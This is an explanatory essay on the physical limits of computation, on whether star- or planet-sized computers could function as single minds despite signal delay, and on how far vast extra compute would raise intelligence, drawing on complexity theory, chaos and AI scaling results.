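Lloyd's result assumes that the computer's entire mass takes part in the computation, so it is not an engineering forecast. In an ordinary object, nearly all of the energy in that mass is locked up in atomic nuclei and does no computing. Releasing it would make the computer more like a nuclear explosion. Gurses calculates that Lloyd's one-litre computer would have to radiate 4 × 10^26 W, about as much as the Sun, at 590 million kelvin to get rid of its errors as fast as its surface allowed. Sandberg quotes Landauer's warning against publishing limits that anyone can derive on a napkin over lunch.

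The theorem is more useful when applied to a part someone might build. A switch that holds 10^-19 J, about the energy of a molecular bond, can change state at most 6 × 10^14 times per second. Sandberg reached nearly the same value by arguing that above about 10^15 changes per second, the energy in each change exceeds the strength of the bonds, and a molecular computer starts to break up. Today's logic gates switch about 3 × 10^9 times per second, so molecular parts could be about 200,000 times faster.

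Heat would stop most designs before they got that far. Sandberg considered a molecular computer with 10^12 bits per cubic centimetre, all switching 10^15 times per second. If every switch erased a bit at the Landauer limit, the computer would release 2.8 million watts per cubic centimetre and vaporise. Only a reversible computer, or one with its working parts spread very thinly, could approach such speeds.

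### How much information can matter hold?

Memory has a limit of its own. Quantum uncertainty makes very similar states impossible to tell apart, so a region with a finite size and a finite energy has only a finite number of distinguishable states. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived an upper bound on the information they can hold. For a sphere of radius R that contains energy E, the bound in bits is

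I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

Replacing E with mc² gives a limit of 2.6 × 10^43 bits multiplied by the mass in kilograms and the radius in metres. A one-kilogram sphere with a volume of one litre has a radius of 6.2 cm, so it could hold at most 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

Nobody has a design that comes near the Bekenstein bound. Sandberg calculates that a kilogram of matter turned entirely into light, and somehow confined to a litre, would hold 2 × 10^31 bits. Molecular memory with about ten atoms per bit, which Drexler thought possible, would hold about 5 × 10^24 bits in a litre. The bound is so much higher because it includes every state that the energy and size could allow, whether or not anyone could prepare it, read it or keep it stable. Black holes do reach the bound, but a one-kilogram black hole would be so small that it would hold only 4 × 10^16 bits, and it would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds.

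### Waiting for a colder universe

As the universe expands, its background radiation cools, which reduces the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argued that a civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible should gather its resources, shut down and wait for the universe to cool. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers, and offered it as a reason why nobody has seen other civilisations.

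The sky will eventually stop cooling. In an accelerating universe, every observer has a horizon beyond which nothing can ever reach them, and that horizon gives off faint radiation at 2.67 × 10^-30 K. The background radiation will cool to that temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. Today's sky is 10^30 times warmer, so a joule saved until then could power 10^30 times as many erasures. On that basis, converting the Earth's entire mass into energy then would power more computation than converting the mass of the whole observable universe would today.

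The practical gain would be much smaller, according to the same paper, because a working computer heats itself. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies, with a radius of 160 million light years. If it ran at the final temperature of the universe, it would need about 10^17 years to cool after each erasure. They think 10^-8 K is more realistic, since below that temperature quantum effects cause more memory errors than heat does. The gain over computing at the temperature of today's sky would then be a factor of about 270 million instead of 10^30. If the civilisation had to finish within 10^33 years because its atoms might decay, it would have to work faster and therefore at a higher temperature, nearly 8 × 10^-6 K, which would reduce the gain to about 360,000.

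Waiting increases the total amount of computation but not the rate. At 10^-8 K, the whole supercluster would run on about 10^10 W, as much as a large power station produces. It would perform around 10^41 erasures per second, about a millionth as many as a room-temperature shell around the Sun. The minds of a civilisation that waited would therefore have to be smaller or slower.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, objected that a computer can also dispose of entropy without heating the sky. It can clear its working memory by swapping each used bit for a blank one, which uses up the blank bit but releases no heat at any temperature. Any matter that is less disordered than it could be can serve the same purpose, and today's universe contains a great deal of it. One bit of order allows one erasure now and will allow exactly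 one in a trillion years, so a civilisation that relies on such matter gains nothing by waiting.

Sandberg and colleagues acknowledged that ordered matter could be used to erase information, but they assumed that someone would have to do work to create the order unless they found it ready-made. The reply is convincing on this point because plenty of ordered matter already exists. This removes the reason for a civilisation to stay completely idle, although a given amount of heat released into the sky will still allow more erasures if it is released later.

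Black holes weaken the case for waiting until the universe cools. Heavier black holes are colder, and one with a billion times the Sun's mass is at about 6 × 10^-17 K, far colder than today's sky. A civilisation that could drop its waste heat into one would already have a very cold sink. But the total number of erasures is limited however the civilisation disposes of its entropy, and Gurses puts the maximum within one observer's horizon at about 5 × 10^122.

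### From 2026 chips to the limits

Chip makers count FLOP, but the Landauer limit applies to bit erasures, so comparing the two requires a conversion. The table below uses ten erasures per FLOP, which Forethought assumes for 8-bit numbers. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so 8 bits are erased, and intermediate steps erase a few more.

The table's figure for the energy efficiency of chips in 2026, 10^12 FLOP/J, comes from Sharma. The speed row assumes that an Nvidia Rubin accelerator, at 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, weighs a kilogram and performs ten elementary steps per FLOP. The memory row assumes one terabyte per kilogram.

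| Limit | Hardware in 2026 | Value at the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast switches that waste a 71 kT barrier, 300 K | 10^12 FLOP/J | 3 × 10^17 FLOP/J | 3 × 10^5 |
| Landauer limit, 300 K | 10^12 FLOP/J | 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/J | 3.5 × 10^7 |
| Landauer limit, 30 K | 10^12 FLOP/J | 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP/J | 3.5 × 10^8 |
| Landauer limit, today's sky at 2.7 K | 10^12 FLOP/J | 4 × 10^21 FLOP/J | 4 × 10^9 |
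| Reversible computing | 10^12 FLOP/J | No fixed value | Unknown |
| Margolus-Levitin theorem, 1 kg | 5 × 10^17 steps/s | 5 × 10^50 steps/s | 10^33 |
| Bekenstein bound, 1 kg in a litre | 8 × 10^12 bits | 1.6 × 10^42 bits | 2 × 10^29 |

The Rubin accelerator peaks at about 2.5 × 10^13 FLOP/J for 4-bit numbers. Using that figure as the starting point would make the four numerical energy gaps about 25 times smaller. It would also change the conversion between operations and bit erasures, since a 4-bit operation erases only about half as many bits.

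With the Sun's full output, the Landauer limit at room temperature allows 1.3 × 10^46 FLOP/s, or about 10^30 brain-equivalents at 10^16 FLOP/s each. Present chips using the same power would provide 4 × 10^22 brain-equivalents.

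## Could a mind the size of a planet or a star act as one?

Whether 10^30 brain-equivalents around a star could form a single mind depends on how quickly they could share their results. Signals take longer to cross a larger computer, and its longer wires leave less room for processors.

### Signal delay and thinking speed

Sandberg compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time its parts take over one processing step:

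S = length / (signal speed × time per step)

The ratio S is the number of steps each part of a mind can complete while a signal crosses the whole mind. A human brain is about 0.1 m long, its signals travel at roughly 100 m/s, and a neuron needs about a millisecond per step. A signal also takes about a millisecond to cross the brain, so S is about 1.

In a solid sphere of radius R, the average distance between two random points is 36R/35. For a sphere the size of the Earth, that is about 6,550 km, which light covers in 22 milliseconds. A gigahertz processor, which takes a billion steps per second, completes 22 million steps in that time. A shell with a radius of 1 AU is 2 AU across, so a signal needs about 1,000 seconds to cross it. The average delay between two points on the shell is about 660 seconds.

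| System | Signal delay | Time per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 1 ms | 1 ms | 1 |
| Microprocessor | 0.3 ns | 1 ns | 0.3 |
| Earth-sized sphere, parts as fast as neurons | 22 ms | 1 ms | 22 |
| Earth-sized sphere, gigahertz parts | 22 ms | 1 ns | 2.2 × 10^7 |
| Shell of radius 1 AU, gigahertz parts | 1,000 s | 1 ns | 10^12 |

The ratio also shows how long a calculation must be before it is worth spreading over the whole system. A single gigahertz processor completes a trillion steps in the time a signal needs to cross the shell, so the far side can't help with a shorter calculation. Some longer calculations don't benefit either. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg 2018) contrasts adding a list of numbers with calculating how three bodies move under one another's gravity. A trillion processors could add a trillion numbers in 40 rounds by summing pairs, then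 pairs of those sums, and so on. In the three-body problem, each step depends on the result of the previous one, so extra processors hardly help.

A high ratio means that the whole is slow compared with its parts, but the whole may still be fast enough for some purposes. The human mind takes a few tenths of a second to act as a whole. Sandberg calculates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend over 30,000 km before light delay slowed it down. A mind the size of the Earth could therefore answer a question as promptly as a person, but a mind the size of the shell could not, because light can cross the shell only about 32,000 times a year. A person who makes three small decisions a second, such as where to look next, makes 32,000 of them in about three hours.

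### Zeus, a computer larger than the Earth

Sandberg's 1999 paper includes a design for Zeus, a "Jupiter brain" or planet-sized computer that could house one mind or a society of software minds. Zeus is a nearly solid sphere of diamond-like carbon, 9,000 km in radius and 1.8 times as massive as the Earth, powered by fusion reactors outside it. A solid diamond sphere could not be much larger, because beyond a radius of about 9,760 km the pressure inside would break the bonds between its atoms. Halving the density would allow twice the radius and four times the mass, but signals would take longer to cross the sphere.

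Zeus runs at 4 K, barely warmer than the night sky. It sheds heat through radiators on a surrounding shield, which also blocks cosmic rays that could flip bits. The low temperature makes thermal errors very rare, but it also limits the heat Zeus can shed to about 10^10 W, the power used by half a billion human brains. Zeus can therefore erase at most 2.6 × 10^32 bits per second, so it has to compute almost entirely with reversible steps.

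Wiring fills nearly all of Zeus. Its processors sit in nodes 0.3 mm across, so light can cross a node in one processing step, which lasts a picosecond (a trillionth of a second). Each node has about 100 links. One goes to a distant part of the sphere and most of the rest go to neighbours, so a message can reach any node through a short chain of others.

A long link is a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide and on average 12,000 km long, so its volume is about 120 cubic millimetres. Two nodes share each link, so there are 60 cubic millimetres of link per node. The node itself occupies 0.027 cubic millimetres, which means long links take up about 2,200 times as much room as the nodes.

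Sandberg puts the nodes in a surface layer 1,350 m deep, like a brain's cortex, and fills the interior with links. The layer has room for about 5 × 10^28 nodes. (The paper gives 5 × 10^37, which does not fit its other figures.) On the same assumptions, nodes and long links would take equal space in a sphere about 4 km in radius. In much larger spheres, doubling the radius doubles the length of the links, so eight times the volume holds only four times as many nodes.

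A signal takes 0.04 seconds on average to travel along a long link, and each node completes 40 billion steps in that time. Heat also limits communication. Each bit must carry energy of at least about kT, where T is the noise temperature of the link. If all of that energy became heat and Zeus divided its 10^10 W equally among its links, each link could carry about 70 bits per second at 4 K. Sandberg expects the actual loss to be a few orders of magnitude smaller, but even then the nodes could share only a tiny fraction of what they computed.

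### Why hot processors have to be small

A planet-sized block of ordinary processors would melt. Sandberg's blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* considers spheres without coolant at 3,600 K, roughly the highest temperature molecular matter can withstand. A sphere that released as much heat per cubic metre as a human brain could have a radius of up to 2 km. At 100 W per cubic centimetre, a high value for present processors, the maximum radius is 29 cm.

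Coolant pipes allow a larger sphere but take up space. In a sphere of fast quantum-dot logic 1 km in radius, the processors would occupy less than 1 percent of the volume. If they ran at 3 percent of full speed, they would release a thousandth of the heat and could occupy 86 percent. Bradbury (1999) objected in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* that a solid computer the size of Jupiter would waste most of its energy on friction from pumping coolant, and he preferred his Matrioshka brain.

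Slowing the processors to 3 percent of their original speed would also let a sphere without coolant have a thousand times the radius and do about 30 million times as much computation in total. But the regions small enough to stay synchronised would grow only 32-fold in radius, so the sphere would be much less unified, with about 32,000 times as many of these regions.

### The case for small, fast minds

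Some writers conclude that planet-sized minds would be pointless. Keith Henson, in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, argues that a mind cannot "be of one mind" if much of it doesn't know the current situation. He expects people to copy their minds into computers and compete to think faster, until they run perhaps a million times faster than a brain. They would then have to live within 300 metres of one another to talk as people do by telephone, with a signal's round trip taking no more than two subjective seconds.

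Henson pictures 28 million such people in a single layer over a sphere 300 metres in diameter, deep in the ocean. They would use over 500 gigawatts, about ten times the average combined power use of the world's data centres in 2025, and need 28,000 tonnes of cooling water every second. Each further tenfold increase in speed would cut the population a hundredfold, because the sphere's area would shrink.

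*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers minds a billion times faster than ours and concludes that each would have to fit inside a desktop computer's case. Even that may be too large, because light would cover only 30 cm per subjective second (the essay mistakenly gives 300 cm). A signal would therefore take about a subjective second to cross the case, compared with a tenth of a second at most in a human brain. Distance already matters to a modest extent in financial trading, where firms pay for space close to an exchange's network connection to gain a few microseconds.

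Henson and the essay make a good case that a fast, unified mind has to be small. But a large mind could be useful too, since it doesn't have to think as fast as its hardware allows. Several readers of the essay replied that an AI with long-term goals could wait. Small computers also hold less memory, so a problem that needs more memory than fits in a desktop case requires a larger, slower system. One reader of Henson's article also noted that small communities could fill the universe if they kept founding new ones.

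### Layers of fast and slow thought

Sandberg suggests that a large mind could work in layers, as the human mind does. Low-level systems in the brain handle most perception and movement, and slower systems built from them step in when needed. People rarely notice the delays. They can become aware of an action several hundred milliseconds after lower levels start it, yet feel that they began it deliberately. Even after surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of their brain, people tend to feel like one person.

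A shell around a star could have many more layers. Chip-sized groups of processors could agree within nanoseconds, building-sized groups within microseconds, and planet-sized groups within a fraction of a second. The whole shell would take from half an hour to several hours to agree, depending on how many messages it needed. Sandberg adds in his blog post that the outside universe could seem to move at a convenient speed to such a civilisation, even if it seemed frozen to its individual members.

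The top layer would have to delegate most decisions. Suppose regions on opposite sides of the shell both need the last of the fuel. If each decides alone, they may commit the same fuel to different projects and not find out for a quarter of an hour. To prevent this, the mind could divide the fuel in advance or let one region decide while the other waits. It could keep its plans consistent at any size, but it would react late to anything unexpected.

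The human brain is good evidence that layers can hide short delays, but weak evidence about a shell. The delay is at most about 10 times as long as a processing step in a brain, and about 10^12 times as long in a shell with gigahertz parts.

### A society of separate minds

A third possibility is that a very large computer would hold many minds that gradually diverged. The LessWrong essay compares this to human history. When news took months to cross a continent, groups invented new words and beliefs faster than these could spread, so languages and cultures split. Modern communications have largely countered this.

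Very fast minds would face long delays again. For minds a million times faster than ours, the average signal would take 6 subjective hours to cross an Earth-sized sphere and 21 subjective years to cross the shell. People already wait six hours for an email, but in 21 years a region could change its goals, culture and even the design of its minds. Sandberg (2018) notes that prices could also differ between distant parts of a fast system.

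Local copies of shared knowledge would reduce the need for messages. Schneider (2024) quotes H. G. Wells, who in 1938 imagined an "all-human cerebrum" of the world's knowledge, with complete copies in Peru, China, Iceland and elsewhere. A star-sized computer could likewise keep copies of its knowledge and goals in different regions. But the copies would start to differ as soon as one region learned something new.

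Firms and scientific communities are familiar examples of groups that think more slowly than their members. A shop assistant answers a customer in seconds, while the board takes months to change the firm's strategy. A scientist may have an idea in a moment, but colleagues may need years to test and accept it. These groups can still achieve things that no member could achieve alone.

Science offers a rough comparison for how well connected larger minds would be. If a thought takes a second and a scientific paper takes six months to appear, a scientist can have about 16 million thoughts before colleagues read the result. For the million-fold minds, the number would be about 22,000 in an Earth-sized sphere and 660 million in the shell. By this measure, the planet would be much better connected than science is, and the shell about 40 times worse.

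The comparison with firms and science fails in two ways. People pass on ideas slowly, in words, and have private interests, whereas the parts of a machine could exchange whole memories and be designed to have the same goals. The machine could therefore be much more unified than a firm with equally long delays. But people also have similar brains and live under common laws and customs, which help them understand and trust one another. Regions of a shell that redesigned themselves between messages might no longer have that much in common.

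### What would count as one mind?

If being one mind means having shared goals and plans that all the parts carry out, a mind can be arbitrarily slow. A shell could qualify, and so could a well-run firm, to some extent. Henson's requirement that the parts know the current situation is much stricter. A shell with fast parts would fail it, and even a human brain meets it only approximately.

One mind could also mean a single stream of experience, but there is no agreed test for that. A reader of the LessWrong essay argued that if consciousness is serial, a single consciousness probably could not stretch from Earth to Jupiter's moons. Signal delay alone does not establish this, because a serial process can have long pauses between its steps.

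The answer affects schemes that tie higher levels of mind to planets and stars, as Orion's Arm does. If small minds win or large computers become societies, a star just supports a larger population of minds than a planet does. Such levels would mean much only if minds are layered, because a star-sized mind could then hold more in memory and take on larger problems than a planet-sized one, though its broadest thoughts would be slower. Bradbury thought the best design depended on the size of the problem, and accepted in a later message that making a star-sized brain larger brought diminishing returns.

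If signal delay were the only limit, a planet-sized mind could act as one at about human speed, while a star-sized mind would behave more like an institution. In the fictional setting Orion's Arm, many star-sized brains avoid this delay by connecting their distant parts through tiny wormholes (Bowers, 2002), but nobody knows whether wormholes that could carry a signal can exist.

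## Would far more thinking make a mind qualitatively more capable?

A planet-sized mind, if it could work as a single mind, might only reach conclusions that people could reach, but sooner and in greater numbers. Or it might understand things that no person could, however long they studied. Most arguments about this rest on analogies with animals or computers. Complexity theory and measurements of AI systems provide firmer evidence, but on narrower questions.

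### The step from chimpanzee to human

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six or seven million years ago, a short time in evolution. A human brain is about three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's and has the same main parts. Yet people have worked out the age of the universe, and no chimpanzee could follow the calculation. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that modest changes to the brain produced a very large gain in ability. If so, a machine with a million times a person's capacity might surpass people by at least as much as people surpass chimpanzees.

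But much of the gap comes from culture. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people with brains roughly as large as ours used stone tools. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at judging space, quantity and cause, and much better at learning from others. Better social learning may have carried our ancestors past a threshold, after which each generation could add to what the last one knew. A species crosses that threshold only once, and an AI trained on human writing starts out past it.

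Chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn to talk, so differences between brains still matter. The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is therefore good evidence that changing a brain's design can make whole new subjects understandable, but much weaker evidence that enlarging a human mind without redesigning it would do so again.

Bostrom's case for quality superintelligence, which is smarter and not just faster, also depends on design. People with congenital amusia can't recognise or hum a simple tune, though they think normally in other ways, because they lack some specialised circuitry. Bostrom infers that there may be talents no human has, and that a machine could have them with no more computing power than a brain. On this view, ten billion times the energy would help mainly by powering a search for better designs.

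### Truths that some minds could never grasp

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if none of its ways of forming concepts could ever lead it to understand that theory. Rats, for example, are presumably closed to particle physics. Such a theory can still be true, and a different kind of mind might understand it easily.

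McGinn thinks people cannot understand the explanation of consciousness. Introspection acquaints us with our experiences but not the brain processes behind them, and looking at the brain reveals only cells and signals in space. McGinn argues that no concept we could derive from either source will connect experiences to brain processes. This is the weakest step, because scientists have formed many concepts far removed from observation, such as curved space-time. We would also expect centuries of failure to explain consciousness if the problem were merely very hard. And people could never confirm that the missing theory was beyond them, because they would not have the theory to compare with their own abilities.

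The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be explained. He starts from the universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks people are "universal explainers" in a similar sense, because they can reach any possible explanation by making guesses and criticising them. If so, another mind could surpass them only in speed and memory, and people can use technology to increase both. Deutsch compares the claim that some things are beyond human understanding in principle to an appeal to the supernatural.

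This argument doesn't show that a person who can compute something can also understand it. Universality means that a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out the program of a far more advanced mind by hand and get the right output, but they might have no idea what it meant. Deutsch needs the further claim that people can always condense a long explanation into concepts they can hold in mind, as algebra students learn to see a formula instead of separate symbols. People have often done this, but that doesn't show they could do it for every explanation.

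The dispute may matter less in practice than in philosophy. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence whose only advantage over humans was speed could eventually design a qualitatively smarter one. Even if people can't understand some subjects, the machines they build might still understand them.

### What does speed add to intelligence?

Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) examines what would happen if parts of a virtual world ran faster. If the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, the inhabitants notice nothing, unless they can see the universe outside slowing down. If only an inhabitant speeds up, it can think longer about each observation and make better-reasoned decisions, but it gets less new information for each hour of thought. If only the surroundings speed up, the inhabitant is better informed but has less time to think. Hutter suspects that both advantages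 have limits, because a limited mind can use only so much information and limited information supports only so much thought.

He also found it implausible that a virtual society with fixed computing resources could have an intelligence explosion, even with better algorithms. That conflicts with the later models of a software explosion.

To ask whether intelligence has a ceiling, Hutter used a formal definition that he had developed with the AI researcher Shane Legg:

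Υ = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−ℓ) × V

V is the total reward an agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments, which have a small ℓ, count for more in the sum Υ (upsilon), which also lies between 0 and 1. An ideal agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer can carry out its calculations, so real agents can only approach that score.

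Intelligence in this sense has an upper limit, and how much that matters depends on how far below it people are. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so extra intelligence doesn't help. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but nobody knows what it is. Hutter considers whether people might already be close to AIXI, in which case machines would be more intelligent than us but not incomprehensibly so. He doubts that people are that close but can't rule it out. He adds that a tiny advantage in Υ might decide who wins a competition, much as a split second decides a race.

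Hutter's chess example also shows how a change of scale can produce a false explosion. If a program's score I rises steadily towards 1, the score for perfect play, then 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity, even though the program has only learned to play perfectly.

His main reason for thinking that intelligence is more than speed is that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, even though nobody can say exactly why. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the AI researcher Toby Walsh shares Vinge's doubt about speeding up a dog's mind and argues that a sped-up dog would still lose to a decent human at chess.

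### Is there a ladder of minds to climb?

All these comparisons assume that one can rank minds by intelligence. Kelly (2017) denies this in *The AI Cargo Cult*, arguing that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, which each species combines differently. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He expects many new kinds of mind, but none better than people at everything, because he thinks a general-purpose design can't outperform specialised ones.

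One mind can still be better than another in nearly every dimension. Ranking a parrot against an octopus is hard, but most people would readily rank both above a worm. Kelly's engineering claim also looks weaker now, because a single language model can translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, tasks that once needed separate software.

His claim that thinking can't replace data is stronger. Reading every existing paper will not reveal how a cell ages if nobody has done the right experiments, and experiments on living cells take days or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider. Simulations run faster than reality only because they leave things out, and someone has to check whether the omissions matter. The need for data is more a limit on how quickly a mind can learn than on what it could eventually understand. A better mind would also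 choose more informative experiments.

In *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences*, an essay on his blog The Technium, Kelly pictures kinds of mind as hills of different heights, where a mind can get stuck at a local maximum like those Chalmers considered. He suggests that a mind unable to design a greater one might still create the conditions for one to evolve. Machine learning already works a little like this, because engineers set up the training but don't design the circuits it produces.

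### Problems that would outlast the universe

Kelly's best reply to arguments like Deutsch's is that the idea of universal computation leaves out time and memory. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains that this matters because some differences in quantity are so vast that they amount to differences in quality, such as that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length.

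Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. The fastest known way to split an n-digit number into its prime factors takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, which eventually grows much faster. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and inefficient if it grows exponentially. Aaronson admits that this rule has exceptions, since a method that takes 1.00000001^n steps would be far faster in practice than one that takes n^10,000.

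In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel raised a question of this kind in a letter to von Neumann. A computer can find out whether a statement has a proof of a given length by checking every string of symbols that long. For a proof 1,000 bits long, there are 2^1000 strings, and Aaronson says the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before a computer could check them all. Gurses puts the maximum number of erasures possible within one observer's horizon at 5 × 10^122, or about 2^408. At one erasure per string, a computer that used all of them would check only about 2^408 of the 2^1000 strings.

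Deutsch could therefore be right that people can find any proof in principle, even if in practice no mind will ever be able to find some of them. A mind with better methods could also find a proof in a day that a less capable mind would not find before the stars burned out. That is a qualitative gap for practical purposes, even if both minds are universal.

Nobody knows whether there is a general shortcut that would let a computer quickly find a solution to any puzzle whose solutions it can quickly check. This is the P versus NP problem, and nearly all complexity theorists assume that no such shortcut exists. If one did exist and were fast enough, Gödel thought, machines could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms.

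### What thirty orders of magnitude would buy

Forethought's estimates allow for about 32 orders of magnitude more effective compute, including all the Sun's energy. The value of 30 of them depends on how the work grows with the size of the problem:

| Steps needed for size n | Largest solvable n with 10^30 times the computation |
|---|---|
| n | 10^30 times larger |
| n² | 10^15 times larger |
| n³ | 10^10 times larger |
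| 1.1^n | Larger by 725 |
| 2^n | Larger by 100 |
| 35^n | Larger by 19 |

The 2^n row describes an exhaustive search through n yes-or-no choices. Since 2^100 is about 10^30, the extra computation adds only about 100 choices. The last row roughly describes looking ahead in chess, where a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. With the extra computation, an exhaustive search could look only 19 moves further ahead, counting each player's moves separately.

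A mind can avoid this limit by using good rules of thumb, or heuristics, to ignore most of the possibilities. If a chess program considered only the two most promising moves in each position, the same computation would let it look 100 moves further ahead. Mathematicians can sometimes exclude nearly all the possibilities and still be certain of the answer. In 2006 a team proved that it had found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, out of more than 10^386,000 possible routes.

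Heuristics work by exploiting patterns, and cipher designers try to leave none. A cipher with a 256-bit key has 2^256 possible keys. A shell of computers around the Sun, running at room temperature and erasing only one bit per key, would need about 3 × 10^22 years to try them all. A mathematical discovery might break the cipher within hours, since nobody has proved that such ciphers are secure.

### Why prediction is harder to improve

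Weather forecasts face a different limit, because the weather is chaotic and small errors grow exponentially. Suppose errors double every d days. If δ is the initial error and Δ is the largest error that leaves a forecast useful, the forecast lasts

T = d × log2(Δ / δ)

If forecast errors double every two days, measurements ten times as precise would extend the forecast by 6.6 days, and measurements 10^30 times as precise would extend it by about 200 days.

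The real gain is probably much smaller. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features of the weather, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from weather systems half the size of the largest to the largest themselves. In a standard theory of turbulence, the same step between systems half as big takes 0.63 times as long, and each further halving shortens it by the same factor. The total time, 5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + ... days, never exceeds 13.5 days. On these figures, measuring ever smaller features would never extend the forecast beyond about two weeks, which is close to meteorologists' usual estimate of the limit.

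A lack of data would also soon limit what extra computation could achieve. Halving the distance between points in a weather model takes about 16 times the computation, because the model then has eight times as many points and twice as many time steps. With 10^30 times the computation, the spacing could shrink from 10 kilometres to a third of a millimetre, but nobody could fill the atmosphere with instruments that close together.

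Heuristics rarely help in forecasting chaotic systems such as the weather, because no algorithm can recover details that the instruments missed and the available data do not imply. Forecasters can sometimes predict something easier, like a season's average temperature instead of the weather on a particular day. Someone who can act on a chaotic system might also steer it with small pushes. But a far larger mind would probably still gain much more in mathematics and design than in long-range forecasting.

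### Measured curves of ability

Experiments with board games show how a learning program's ability rises with computation. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The networks learned through self-play, using the AlphaZero algorithm, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. In the middle of the range of training computation, each tenfold increase added about 500 points of Elo, the rating system used in chess, and a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the games. The gains stopped once the networks played perfectly.

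Jones looked for sudden jumps in ability, which might have meant that a network had reached a key insight, but ability rose smoothly. He noticed that a much simpler game gives similar odds. Each player draws random numbers, with the number of draws proportional to its computation, and the highest number wins. If Hex worked like that, extra computation would only provide more attempts at finding a good strategy. Jones cautions that the match could be a coincidence.

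Jones's results also show how much less computation learned heuristics can need than exhaustive search. The computation needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one cell per side. If that trend continued, 10^30 times as much computation would be enough to go from a 9 × 9 board to about 44 × 44. The same increase would only be enough to reach 12 × 12 by checking every arrangement of empty, black and white cells. But his data cover just seven board sizes, so the figure of 44 is a very long extrapolation.

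*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that Elo rose with the logarithm of computation in Connect Four and Pentago. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), such regularities let researchers calculate in advance the best network size for a given training budget.

A program can also use computation to search during a game. Jones found that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search. But more search improved any one network only up to a plateau. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to some of these data and accurately predicted results for larger searches than those used in the fit.

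Language models that reason at length before answering show a similar pattern. On OpenAI's charts for its model o1, announced in 2024, a hundredfold increase in run-time computation raised the score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from about 20 to 80 percent. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. On OpenAI's 2025 chart for the next model, o3, roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score on another version of the test from about 26 to 88 percent. These scores can't exceed 100 percent, so the curves must flatten eventually even if ability keeps rising.

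Results from 2026 support the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency corresponds to 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AI agents in METR's speedrun test, like Jones's networks, gained little from extra run-time computation after a certain point. Better training may raise that plateau, but none of these experiments covers anything close to 30 orders of magnitude.

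### Turning effective compute into ability

Forecasts of very large minds need some way to convert computation into ability. Forethought equates every thousandfold increase in effective compute with a jump in ability the size of the one between successive GPT generations. Davidson and Houlden also assume that the recent relationship between compute and ability continues. They say the gains could be smaller if AI developers have to spend a lot of computation on producing good training data, or larger if developers find designs that make better use of computation.

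Greenblatt (2025), of the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a more detailed conversion in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* For each tenfold increase in effective compute from better software, he guesses that a company could run three times as many copies of an AI, each thinking 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better at its profession. A standard deviation is a measure of spread, and moving up by one takes a professional from the middle of a field to about the top 16 percent. The copies and speed are a choice about how to use the gain, while the 1.2 rests on four rough comparisons:

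| Comparison | Standard deviations per tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human exams | About 1 |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 in programming and mathematics contests | About 1 |
| The Go program AlphaGo Zero during training | 2 to 4 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 6 |

Greenblatt supposes that the first AI systems to fully automate AI research would amount to 20,000 researchers nearly as good as the best humans, each thinking 50 times as fast. A million-fold gain in effective compute would turn them into 20 million researchers thinking 200 times as fast. Each would be about six standard deviations better than the best human, a larger gap than the one between the best human and the middle of the field. Greenblatt calls the exercise speculative. He warns that human variation probably ends at seven to nine standard deviations above the middle, and that the benefits of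 extra ability might become much smaller just beyond the human range.

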